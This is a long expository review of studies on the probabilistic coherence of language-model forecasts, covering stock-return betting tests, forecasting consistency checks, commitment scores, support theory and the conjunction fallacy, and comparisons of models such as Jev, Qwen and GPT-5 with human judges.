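Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 "stock-days". For each one, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the possible values of *z* for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "below −1" or "below −1 or above 1", excluding the impossible and certain events. The model gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, each in a separate session.

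They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's result is worse than that of the Mars credences. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

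The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The models' average Brier scores, here calculated per event, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason for this narrow range is that nobody can predict daily returns well. If every stock's returns did follow the normal distribution, a forecaster who used it would expect a score of about 0.205.

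The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Better models may be better at both, so this doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the forecasts, so their accuracy scores might reflect a few memorized outcomes.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for all their other experiments, and it gave about 345,500 of the study's 365,100 answers. They chose it partly because it had looked particularly coherent in early trials on other data. It also has open weights, and it was released before the first forecast date, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. The results that follow therefore describe a single model with unusually little incoherence to begin with. A proportionally large increase may still be small in absolute terms, and results might differ for a less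 coherent model.

### Linked questions

Incoherence rose when the questions connected two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of both stocks and asked the 14 questions about each. They also asked for the probabilities of all 16 combinations of ranges, such as stock A's return being below −1 while stock B's is between 0 and 1. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the main test. Questions that connected returns on different days had a similar effect.

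Adding questions can never lower the measure, so some increase is unsurprising. To separate the effect of links from the effect of the number of questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions. Every set contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations with stock B. In the "linked" sets, the combinations divided one of A's ranges into all its parts, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The linked sets allowed 0.00097 more profit on average, and a version with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021. The model was therefore less coherent when its answers had to satisfy the additional sum.

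### Irrelevant remarks and other changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven versions made the model significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect, as did remarks that the person's phone battery was at 70% or that they felt scared about the stock.

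The two notes with the largest effects are harder to judge. In one, the person reported feeling optimistic, and in the other, they gave a gut estimate of around 70%. The second note accompanied every question, so it supported an event in one session and the opposite event in another. A forecaster who gave the person's guess a little weight each time would raise both probabilities and look incoherent, even though each answer was reasonable given the information in its session. This reasoning can't justify any effect from the notes about coffee and the phone battery, because they are irrelevant to the events.

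Relevant information had mixed effects. Giving the model a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to do this count itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent. Naming the company made the model slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company made it much less coherent.

Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's answers over five repetitions reduced its incoherence only a little. The average of several sets of answers can't be more incoherent than the sets are on average, but the model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its incoherence was mostly systematic and there was little random variation to remove.

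Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when all the questions appear together, but this doesn't show whether it would give the same probabilities in separate sessions, which is how most users would ask.

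### Events up to ten years away

All of those outcomes were already known to Andrews and Sarkar, although the calculation didn't use them. To test the method on unsettled claims, they asked about the stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years after the original date, assuming that the stock was still trading. The average profits were:

| Time until the event | Average profit | 95% confidence interval |
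|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The model was three to four times as incoherent about the distant events as about the next day, but no worse at ten years than at two. Distance may not be the cause, because the prompt for the distant events was also longer and included conditions about the stock's survival. This model was sensitive to much smaller changes in wording.

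### Forecasting checks on real-world questions

Stock returns are convenient because a program can work out every logical relation between the events. For questions about politics or science, someone has to write the related claims and check that they are logically related. Researchers had done this earlier, testing one rule at a time.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can verify. One of their tests used 380 forecasting questions, most of them about events after 2025, and applied four checks:

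- Negation: this is complementarity. They used 175 pairs.
- Paraphrase: four wordings of the same question should get the same answer. They used 104 questions.
- Change over time: forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 should move in the only possible direction. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall. They used 50 questions.
- Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B happen. They used 51 sets of questions.

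They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The percentages of strong violations were:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks like Bayes' rule may keep exposing failures after models have mastered simple ones. But their scoring exaggerates the contrast. They count a score above 0.2 as a strong violation on either check. The negation score is how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation are from adding up to 1, so the sum must be off by more than 0.2. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products that should be equal, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough.

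Instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and then answer both was meant to make it more consistent. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five more failures, so the increases are weak evidence of harm. The results do suggest that a model can improve on one check without becoming more coherent in general.

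*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured them all in the same unit, again a bettor's guaranteed profit. Here the bettor profits by changing the model's probabilities rather than by buying bets at fixed prices. Replacing a probability *p* with *q* earns log *q* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor can change these to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earn about 0.01 either way. A check counted as failed when the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01.

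The logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Suppose a claim and its negation are given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 in one case, and 0.89 and 0.01 in another. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give each pair a profit of 0.05. With the logarithmic rule, the profits are 0.010 and 0.057. The logarithmic rule seems better for rare events, because the two answers in the second pair imply very different probabilities for the negation, 0.11 and 0.01.

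Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and wrote others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to generate the related questions and reject faulty ones. They also wrote 900 questions that will resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 checks from them. The table gives the percentage of checks that two 2024 OpenAI models failed.

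| Check | Rule | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% | 23% |
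| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% | 65% |
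| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% | 35% |

GPT-4o rarely failed the "consequence" check, which tests monotonicity, but failed about half of the negation checks. These failure rates aren't directly comparable, because monotonicity is an inequality that a wide range of numbers can satisfy, whereas the negation rule is an equation that leaves little room for error.

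Because the website and news questions had already resolved, Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy across their forecasters. Forecasters that did worse on the conditional check tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent about negation tended to be *less* accurate. Consistency about negation alone therefore looks like a poor guide to the quality of a model's forecasts, though the forecasters used only eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and other models might show a different pattern.

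These checks cover conditional probabilities, which Andrews and Sarkar did not ask about, and a much wider range of subjects, but each check examines only a few claims at a time. The linear program would find any inconsistency in the whole set of unconditional answers, even one that no named check tests for.

### Coherence by committing to nothing

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies complementarity, and Paleka and colleagues mention that it would also pass the paraphrase and expected evidence checks. By the rules in the table, it would pass seven of the ten checks, failing only "but" and the two conditional checks. This may help explain why the conditional checks were the better guides to accuracy.

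If a model answered 0.5 to all of Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions, its probabilities for the four ranges, which form a full partition, would sum to 2 instead of 1. The profit from betting against it would be 0.25 per unit staked, a worse result than any of the 15 models had. But a model could be perfectly coherent without looking at the stock's returns if it gave each range 0.25, each pair of ranges 0.5 and each set of three 0.75.

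Penalties are even easier to avoid if the evaluator penalises a model only when its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to more than 1, as is fair for borderline cases. A model that gave 0 to every claim and every negation would never be penalised.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a model that came close to doing this. They gave four small open models 204 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion. They asked the models separately whether the premises implied the conclusion and whether they implied its negation, and calculated the probability of "yes" from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Consistent premises can't imply both, but they may imply neither, so the two probabilities can properly sum to less than 1.

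The sum of the two is what Mohammad and Hasan call the commitment score, and the amount by which it exceeds 1, if any, is the violation. They then turned the probabilities into verdicts. The verdict is "true" if the conclusion's probability is at least 0.60 and exceeds that of its negation by at least 0.10, "false" in the reverse case, and "uncertain" otherwise. Coverage is the share of problems on which the verdict is "true" or "false". Mohammad and Hasan report these averages:

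| Model | Commitment | Violation | Coverage | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 56.5% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the best score on violations, but it gave a verdict of "true" or "false" on only 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama tended to say yes to both questions, which produced a violation on every problem. Increasing the size of Llama 3 from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't help. Coverage fell from 56.9% to 39.6%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.4%.

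Mohammad and Hasan propose that evaluators report commitment, coverage and accuracy alongside violations. A model that gives 0.5 and 0.5 to every problem has no violations and a perfect commitment score of 1, but coverage reveals that it never reaches a verdict. Much of the trade-off they describe between coherence and commitment follows from the definitions, since the violation is the commitment score minus 1 whenever that score exceeds 1. A model can still have a commitment of exactly 1 and no violations.

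Low commitment is sometimes correct. If the premises settle nothing, both answers should be "no" and the ideal commitment score is 0. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy figures imply that about 66 of its 189 "uncertain" verdicts were correct. The other 123 or so were wrong because the premises did settle the matter. Mohammad and Hasan could tell the correct verdicts from the wrong ones because their problems came with answers.

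For unsettled claims, an evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by penalising sums below 1 as well as sums above it. For claims that may have no truth value, an evaluator who offers "neither" as an answer can include some clear cases among the borderline ones. If the question is whether a man is bald, a high probability for "neither" may reflect a view about vagueness when his hair is slightly thinning, but it is evasive when he has no hair at all.

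## Do the probabilities of separate alternatives add up, and do people do better?

When people rate alternatives one at a time, their probabilities usually sum to about 1 for two alternatives and to more than 1 for three or more. Some language models also give probabilities that sum to more than 1, while others give probabilities that sum to less, and the direction of the error can depend on how the probabilities are read out. In a large comparison, GPT-5 was far more coherent than people, but its most impressive result came from questions where it could see its own earlier answers.

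### Support theory

People in one experiment put the probability of dying of cancer in the United States at 18%, of a heart attack at 22%, and of another natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants put the probability of dying of any natural cause at only 58%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

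Each description has some degree of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The fraction and its counterpart with A and B swapped sum to 1, so people should obey complementarity on average. But a description that lists its parts, such as "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause", tends to get more support than one that doesn't, such as "a natural cause". Tversky and Koehler call listing the parts "unpacking".

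Suppose three equally good candidates apply for a job, and each has a support of 1. "One of the other two" brings less to mind than the two names would, so its support is 1.5 instead of 2. The first candidate's probability is then 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the probability that one of the others gets the job is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. These two probabilities sum to 1. But when each candidate is judged separately, each gets a probability of 0.4, and the three sum to 1.2.

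### The conjunction fallacy

People also break monotonicity. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people still ranked it higher, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

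Tversky and Kahneman attribute the mistake to resemblance. When 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. Ease of recall can have a similar effect. People expected four pages of a novel to contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but fewer than five with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place.

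Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that guard against this reading and similar ones. In these experiments, the share of people who commit the fallacy falls from over 80% to between 10% and 50%.

### Incoherence as noise

Costello and Watts argue that people's underlying beliefs may be coherent and that random errors make their answers look otherwise. In their model, someone estimates the probability of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. Each day has a small chance *d* of being miscounted, in either direction. If the true share of rainy days is P, the count includes a share P(1 − *d*) of rainy days that the person reads correctly and (1 − P)*d* of dry days that the person mistakes for rainy ones. The average estimate is therefore

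(1 − 2*d*)P + *d*

When *d* is 0.1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 on average and 0.8 becomes 0.74, so the random errors pull estimates toward 0.5. For a claim and its negation, the two shifts cancel and the average total stays at 1. For a partition into *n* alternatives, the average total is 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*, which is 1.1 for three alternatives and 1.8 for ten. The model thus predicts the same totals as support theory without assuming anything about descriptions.

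Random error also produces conjunction fallacies. If "cold and cloudy" is nearly as probable as "cold", random errors will sometimes make the estimate for "cold and cloudy" higher than the estimate for "cold", though in no more than half of cases.

To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of answers in which the pull should cancel out. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is always 0 for a coherent person. They asked 83 people about pairs of weather conditions in Ireland. With answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the combination averaged 0.66, even though the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of their conjunction judgements.

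That result is striking, but it concerns averages. The combination had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a typical set of four answers was badly incoherent. The second experiment also fit the prediction less well than the first. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should have been 0 averaged 3.82. If we treat the 594 values of each as independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from 0. Costello and Watts report that the two averages cancel when pooled, but their model predicts 0 for each.

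### The first tests on language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) appears to be the first paper to apply these combinations to language models. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 12 pairs of weather conditions in England and 12 pairs of political, economic and technological claims about the world by 2025, such as "Greece left the EU". For each pair, they asked for six probabilities in separate prompts: A, B, both, either, A without B, and B without A.

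They combined the answers in eight ways, each of which gives 0 for coherent probabilities. The combinations differ in how many more terms they add than subtract:

| Extra added terms | Example | Average if noise pulls toward 0.5 | Result if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | *d* | 0.5 |
| 2 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2*d* | 1 |

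All four models followed the human pattern, with larger errors in combinations that had more extra terms. The larger model in each family had smaller errors, but no model was coherent. The last two examples in the table test additivity, because they compare "A or B" with the mutually exclusive parts that make it up. The probabilities the models gave to the parts added up to more than the probability they gave to "A or B".

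A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern, as the last column shows and as Zhu and Griffiths note. Anything that pulls answers toward the middle will produce it, so we can't tell from the pattern whether the answers come from coherent beliefs.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation from Costello and Watts's, called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that someone imagines *N* instances, counts how many fit, and then combines the count with a prior expectation that favours middling probabilities. If β measures the strength of that expectation, the average answer for a true credence θ is

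(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1, the same as in the noise model when *d* is 0.1. In general, the two formulas match when *d* equals β/(*N* + 2β), so we can't distinguish the two explanations by average answers.

The spread of repeated answers might distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from Costello and Watts's original model. The Bayesian Sampler predicts that answers vary most for events with probabilities near 0.5, while the original model predicts the same spread for every event. The language models' answers varied most near 0.5, as people's do. But answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary whatever produces them, so this is modest support for the Bayesian Sampler.

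Random variation in the output isn't the main cause. The first version of the paper reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the models only slightly more incoherent, so most of the incoherence was already there when the models always chose the most likely token. (The later version omits this comparison from its results.) Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from training models to predict the next word. By de Finetti's theorem, such predictions can be rewritten as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which Zhu and Griffiths take to be the probability of the event. The theorem assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, but word order does matter in a sentence, and they concede that the assumption may fail for tokens. All four models in the experiment were trained to predict the next word, so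 there was no other kind of model to compare them with.

### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and on Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev reads a description of a case and a question about it, and returns probabilities instead of text.

The test had 160 items, each with three labels, and the prompt said that exactly one label applied. In 100 of the items, the models had to say whether one sentence made another definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, they had to say whether passages from a medical study supported the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to its research question. People often disagree about such labels. For one pair of sentences about screening for substance abuse, 60 of 100 annotators chose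 "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and three "entailment". Some of the items are therefore close to borderline cases.

For every item, Li and colleagues asked ten questions in separate requests:

- Is the label X? (Three questions, one for each label.)
- Is the label not X? (Three questions.)
- Is the label either Y or Z? (Three questions, which mean the same as the previous three.)
- Which label applies? (One question.)

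They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first token of its reply and by asking it to state them. The stated probabilities cover only the first two kinds of question, so the last total in this table is calculated from their average:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss for a claim and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total for a claim and its negation | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
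| Pairs with "yes" to both, of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities were below 0.5 for both a claim and its negation in 41% of pairs, whereas its stated probabilities were more often above 0.5 for both. These opposite errors came from the same model and nearly the same prompts, so neither can simply reflect what Qwen believes.

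Stated probabilities were off by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but those errors were much larger than Jev's.

### Noise and other explanations

Jev's answers to identical requests differ by 0.012 on average, so even if Jev were coherent, its probabilities for a claim and its negation would add up to slightly more or less than 1. To estimate the size of this error, Li and colleagues asked every question twice, added up the probabilities for each claim and its negation in each round, and took the difference between the two totals, which can only come from random variation. They divided this difference by √2 because the difference between two equally noisy totals has a standard deviation √2 times that of one total. The average result, which they call the noise floor, was 0.013. Jev's totals actually missed 1 by 0.064, about five times the noise floor.

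A confident model can look coherent only because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for error. Li and colleagues therefore compared Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities on the 253 pairs where the two gave the claim itself similar probabilities. Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the gap was as wide as before.

Double negatives such as "The label is not contradiction", which a model might misread, don't explain the misses either. Without the labels that denote falsity, Qwen's average miss rose to 0.385. Qwen did worst on "entailment", giving it an average probability of 0.11 and "not entailment" only 0.42.

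The experiment used only one wording of each question, which matters more for Jev than for Qwen. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing here, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its complementarity error. Part of Jev's apparent incoherence may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing. Qwen's first-token answers to the two wordings differed by 0.106, far less than its complementarity error of 0.293.

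### Where the extra 0.14 comes from

Because exactly one of three labels applies, a coherent model's answers to "Is it X?" must average 1/3 over the three labels, whatever it thinks of the item. Its answers to the other two kinds of yes/no question must average 2/3. Li and colleagues could thus see which kind of question caused the trouble:

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
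|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | – |

Jev's answer for a single label is 0.047 too high on average. Adding the answers for a claim and its negation includes this excess once, while adding the answers for the three labels includes it three times, which gives the extra 0.14.

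Two of Jev's three averages closely fit a pull toward 0.5. In Costello and Watts's formula, a total of 1.14 for three labels implies that *d* is 0.14. An answer that should average 2/3 would then average 0.72 × 0.667 + 0.14 = 0.62, and Jev's average for "either Y or Z" was 0.624. The formula fails for "not X", which should also average 0.62 but averaged 0.674. Random error in Jev's output doesn't cause the pull, since repeated answers barely differ.

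Support theory fits the results no better. It correctly predicts that Jev's probabilities for the three labels will add up to more than 1. But it also predicts that "either Y or Z", which lists the possibilities, will get a higher probability than "not X", which doesn't. Both models gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability, by 0.050 on average for Jev and by 0.063 for Qwen's first-token probabilities.

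Qwen's first-token probabilities contradict both theories because they are below the coherent average for every kind of question. A pull toward 0.5 would have raised the probabilities for single labels.

Qwen's misses grew with disagreement among the human annotators (a correlation of 0.45, against 0.08 for Jev). This could reflect treating the labels as borderline in the way that Field recommends, where it is reasonable to give low probabilities to both a claim and its negation. But Qwen's answers don't fit a belief function, which must give "Y or Z" at least the sum of what it gives Y and Z separately. Its single labels averaged 0.238, so its answers to "either Y or Z" should have averaged at least 0.476, but they averaged 0.435. The prompt also ruled out borderline cases by stating that exactly one label applied. These figures are less certain than they look because in 30% of the "either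 Y or Z" questions, the tokens for "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the probability, and rescaling hid the rest.

Asking "Which label applies?" guarantees a total of 1, because Jev divides a fixed total among the options. But the probability it gives a label this way differed by 0.091 from the one it gave when asked about that label separately, and by 0.096 after the three separate answers were rescaled to sum to 1. Putting all ten questions in one request didn't make Jev more coherent, whereas GPT-OSS-120B became almost coherent when given related questions together.

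### Jev and the conjunction fallacy

Jev did well on monotonicity in this test, breaking it by more than 0.05 in only 8.4% of checks. Monotonicity requires that a claim be no more probable than anything it implies. For example, if the label is neutral, it isn't entailment, so "neutral" can't be more probable than "not entailment".

Jev was much less reliable with stories about people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Jev could tell which of two statements was more probable: that someone had a certain job, or that the person had that job and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem. In an edited version with the same logic, it chose wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

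Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more problems and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the responses. It was always right on 11 problems and always wrong on nine, and on two others its answer depended entirely on which statement came first. They varied the problems' subject, language and grammar, so the 54% isn't an estimate of how often Jev errs in general use.

Consistent failure is harder to explain with the noise model than a high failure rate. If Jev's underlying probabilities obeyed the rule and only random errors reversed them, it should be right at least half the time on every problem. Jev may have solved the original Linda problem because it was familiar with the famous puzzle, although the experiment can't establish that. Either way, a model's correct answer to the Linda problem is poor evidence that it obeys monotonicity elsewhere.

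### GPT-5 against 553 people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) directly compares GPT-5 with people. Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues had asked people how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states. Each person answered 78 questions about three states, such as how likely Biden was to win "Ohio", "Ohio and Missouri" or "Ohio or Missouri".

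Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, one for each person in two of the original groups. Every session began by giving GPT-5 that person's age, sex, education and home state. The results were:

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss for the two candidates in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
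| "And" judged more probable than at least one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those in which it beat both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judged less probable than at least one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

People did very badly on the four possible results, such as Biden winning both states or Trump winning both. Their totals missed 1 by an average of 1.25. A total can't fall short of 1 by more than 1, so the four probabilities usually summed to more than 2. If nearly all the totals were too high, the average answer was about 0.56. The random errors Costello and Watts describe can't raise this average above 0.5, so noise of that kind doesn't fully explain the human answers either.

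The figure of 0.00004 is almost perfect. There were 553 sessions with three states each, which makes 1,659 pairs. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so at most about seven of those pairs can have failed to add up to 100%.

### What GPT-5 could see

The wording of the questions is one reason to discount that figure as evidence of coherent credences. The negation of "Trump wins Ohio" was "Biden wins Ohio", and election forecasts routinely give the two main candidates shares that add up to 100%. None of the questions used the word "not", so they didn't test how GPT-5 handles an explicit negation.

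A more serious problem is that GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. To imitate human memory, Imannezhad and colleagues showed it its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states always came first, so when GPT-5 reached the second candidate in a state, it could always see its answer for the first and needed only to subtract. People also had both questions in the same block and still missed by 0.248, so GPT-5 made better use of the opportunity. But the result doesn't show how it would answer in separate conversations.

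After the first seven of the 72 remaining "and" questions, GPT-5 could no longer see any of its answers about single states, and it broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of cases. This worse result is probably a better guide to how GPT-5 behaves when related questions arrive separately. But the study never varied the number of visible answers, so we can't be sure that losing sight of them made the difference.

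Each of these fallacies is also a failure of additivity. The probability that Biden wins Ohio should equal the probability that he wins Ohio and Missouri plus the probability that he wins Ohio and loses Missouri. If the first part alone exceeds the whole, so does the sum. GPT-5's probabilities for the four combined results summed almost exactly to 1, so they were more consistent with one another than with its answers about single states.

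The 18.8% rate may still exaggerate the problem, because Imannezhad and colleagues counted any excess, even one percentage point. Judging from GPT-5's average gap between the candidates, Biden's average chance in Missouri was about 9%. If he was nearly certain to win Michigan whenever he won Missouri, his chance of winning both should have been almost 9% too, so a tiny variation in the answers could make it higher than his chance of winning Missouri.

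Imannezhad and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 almost never rated an "and" statement as more probable than both of its parts. They also noticed that sessions with more errors on "and" statements had more errors on "or" statements (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people). They compare these patterns with an early model of human judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In that model, considering one claim changes how a person judges the next.

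Ordinary logic may explain both findings. "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" is false exactly when Trump wins both. If GPT-5's probabilities for these two claims sum to 1, as its probabilities for the two candidates do, then every "or" error about Biden is an "and" error of the same size about Trump. The two error rates should then be nearly equal, as they were. Double errors may be missing because they require a much higher answer. An answer of 10% for Biden winning both Michigan and Missouri would exceed his chance in Missouri, but it would have to be above about 70%, his chance in Michigan, to exceed both.

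### Did GPT-5 know who won?

GPT-5 answered five years after the election, and the instruction to respond as if the result were unknown can't remove the result from its training. If GPT-5 had been reporting the result, its answers would have been statements of fact rather than credences.

GPT-5 doesn't seem to have relied on knowledge of the 2020 result, since it favoured Trump in Georgia by 10 points on average, although Biden won the state. Imannezhad and colleagues also repeated the test in 100 sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 12.9% of these cases, fewer than before, and its complementarity didn't change significantly. Knowledge of the outcome therefore doesn't explain its advantage over people. However, GPT-5 could still see its earlier answers in the 2028 test, so they may have helped it stay coherent.

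Other differences make it hard to say how much more rational GPT-5 is. People gave first impressions, as instructed. GPT-5 got the same instruction, but its default reasoning setting meant it could work through a question before answering. The 553 GPT-5 sessions also all used the same model, so they can't be treated as independent judges. Because the personal details had little measurable effect on its errors, the sessions mostly show how consistently the model behaves.

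### More than two alternatives

Across these studies, a good score on complementarity is weak evidence of additivity, because a pull toward 0.5 cancels out with two alternatives but accumulates with more. Jev's probabilities for three labels totaled 1.14. If the same pull applied to ten alternatives, the formula would give a total of 1 + 8 × 0.14, or 2.12. Nobody has tested Jev with ten alternatives, and the pull may weaken for small probabilities, but evaluators should still test sets of at least three alternatives.

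The direction of the error varies across models and readouts. For the models Zhu and Griffiths tested, and for Jev, the probabilities of the parts added up to more than the probability of the whole, as they do for people. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the parts added up to too little, while its stated ones were about right on average. In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example about a stock, the two parts came to slightly less than the whole. Correcting every model for the human error would increase the error in some of them.

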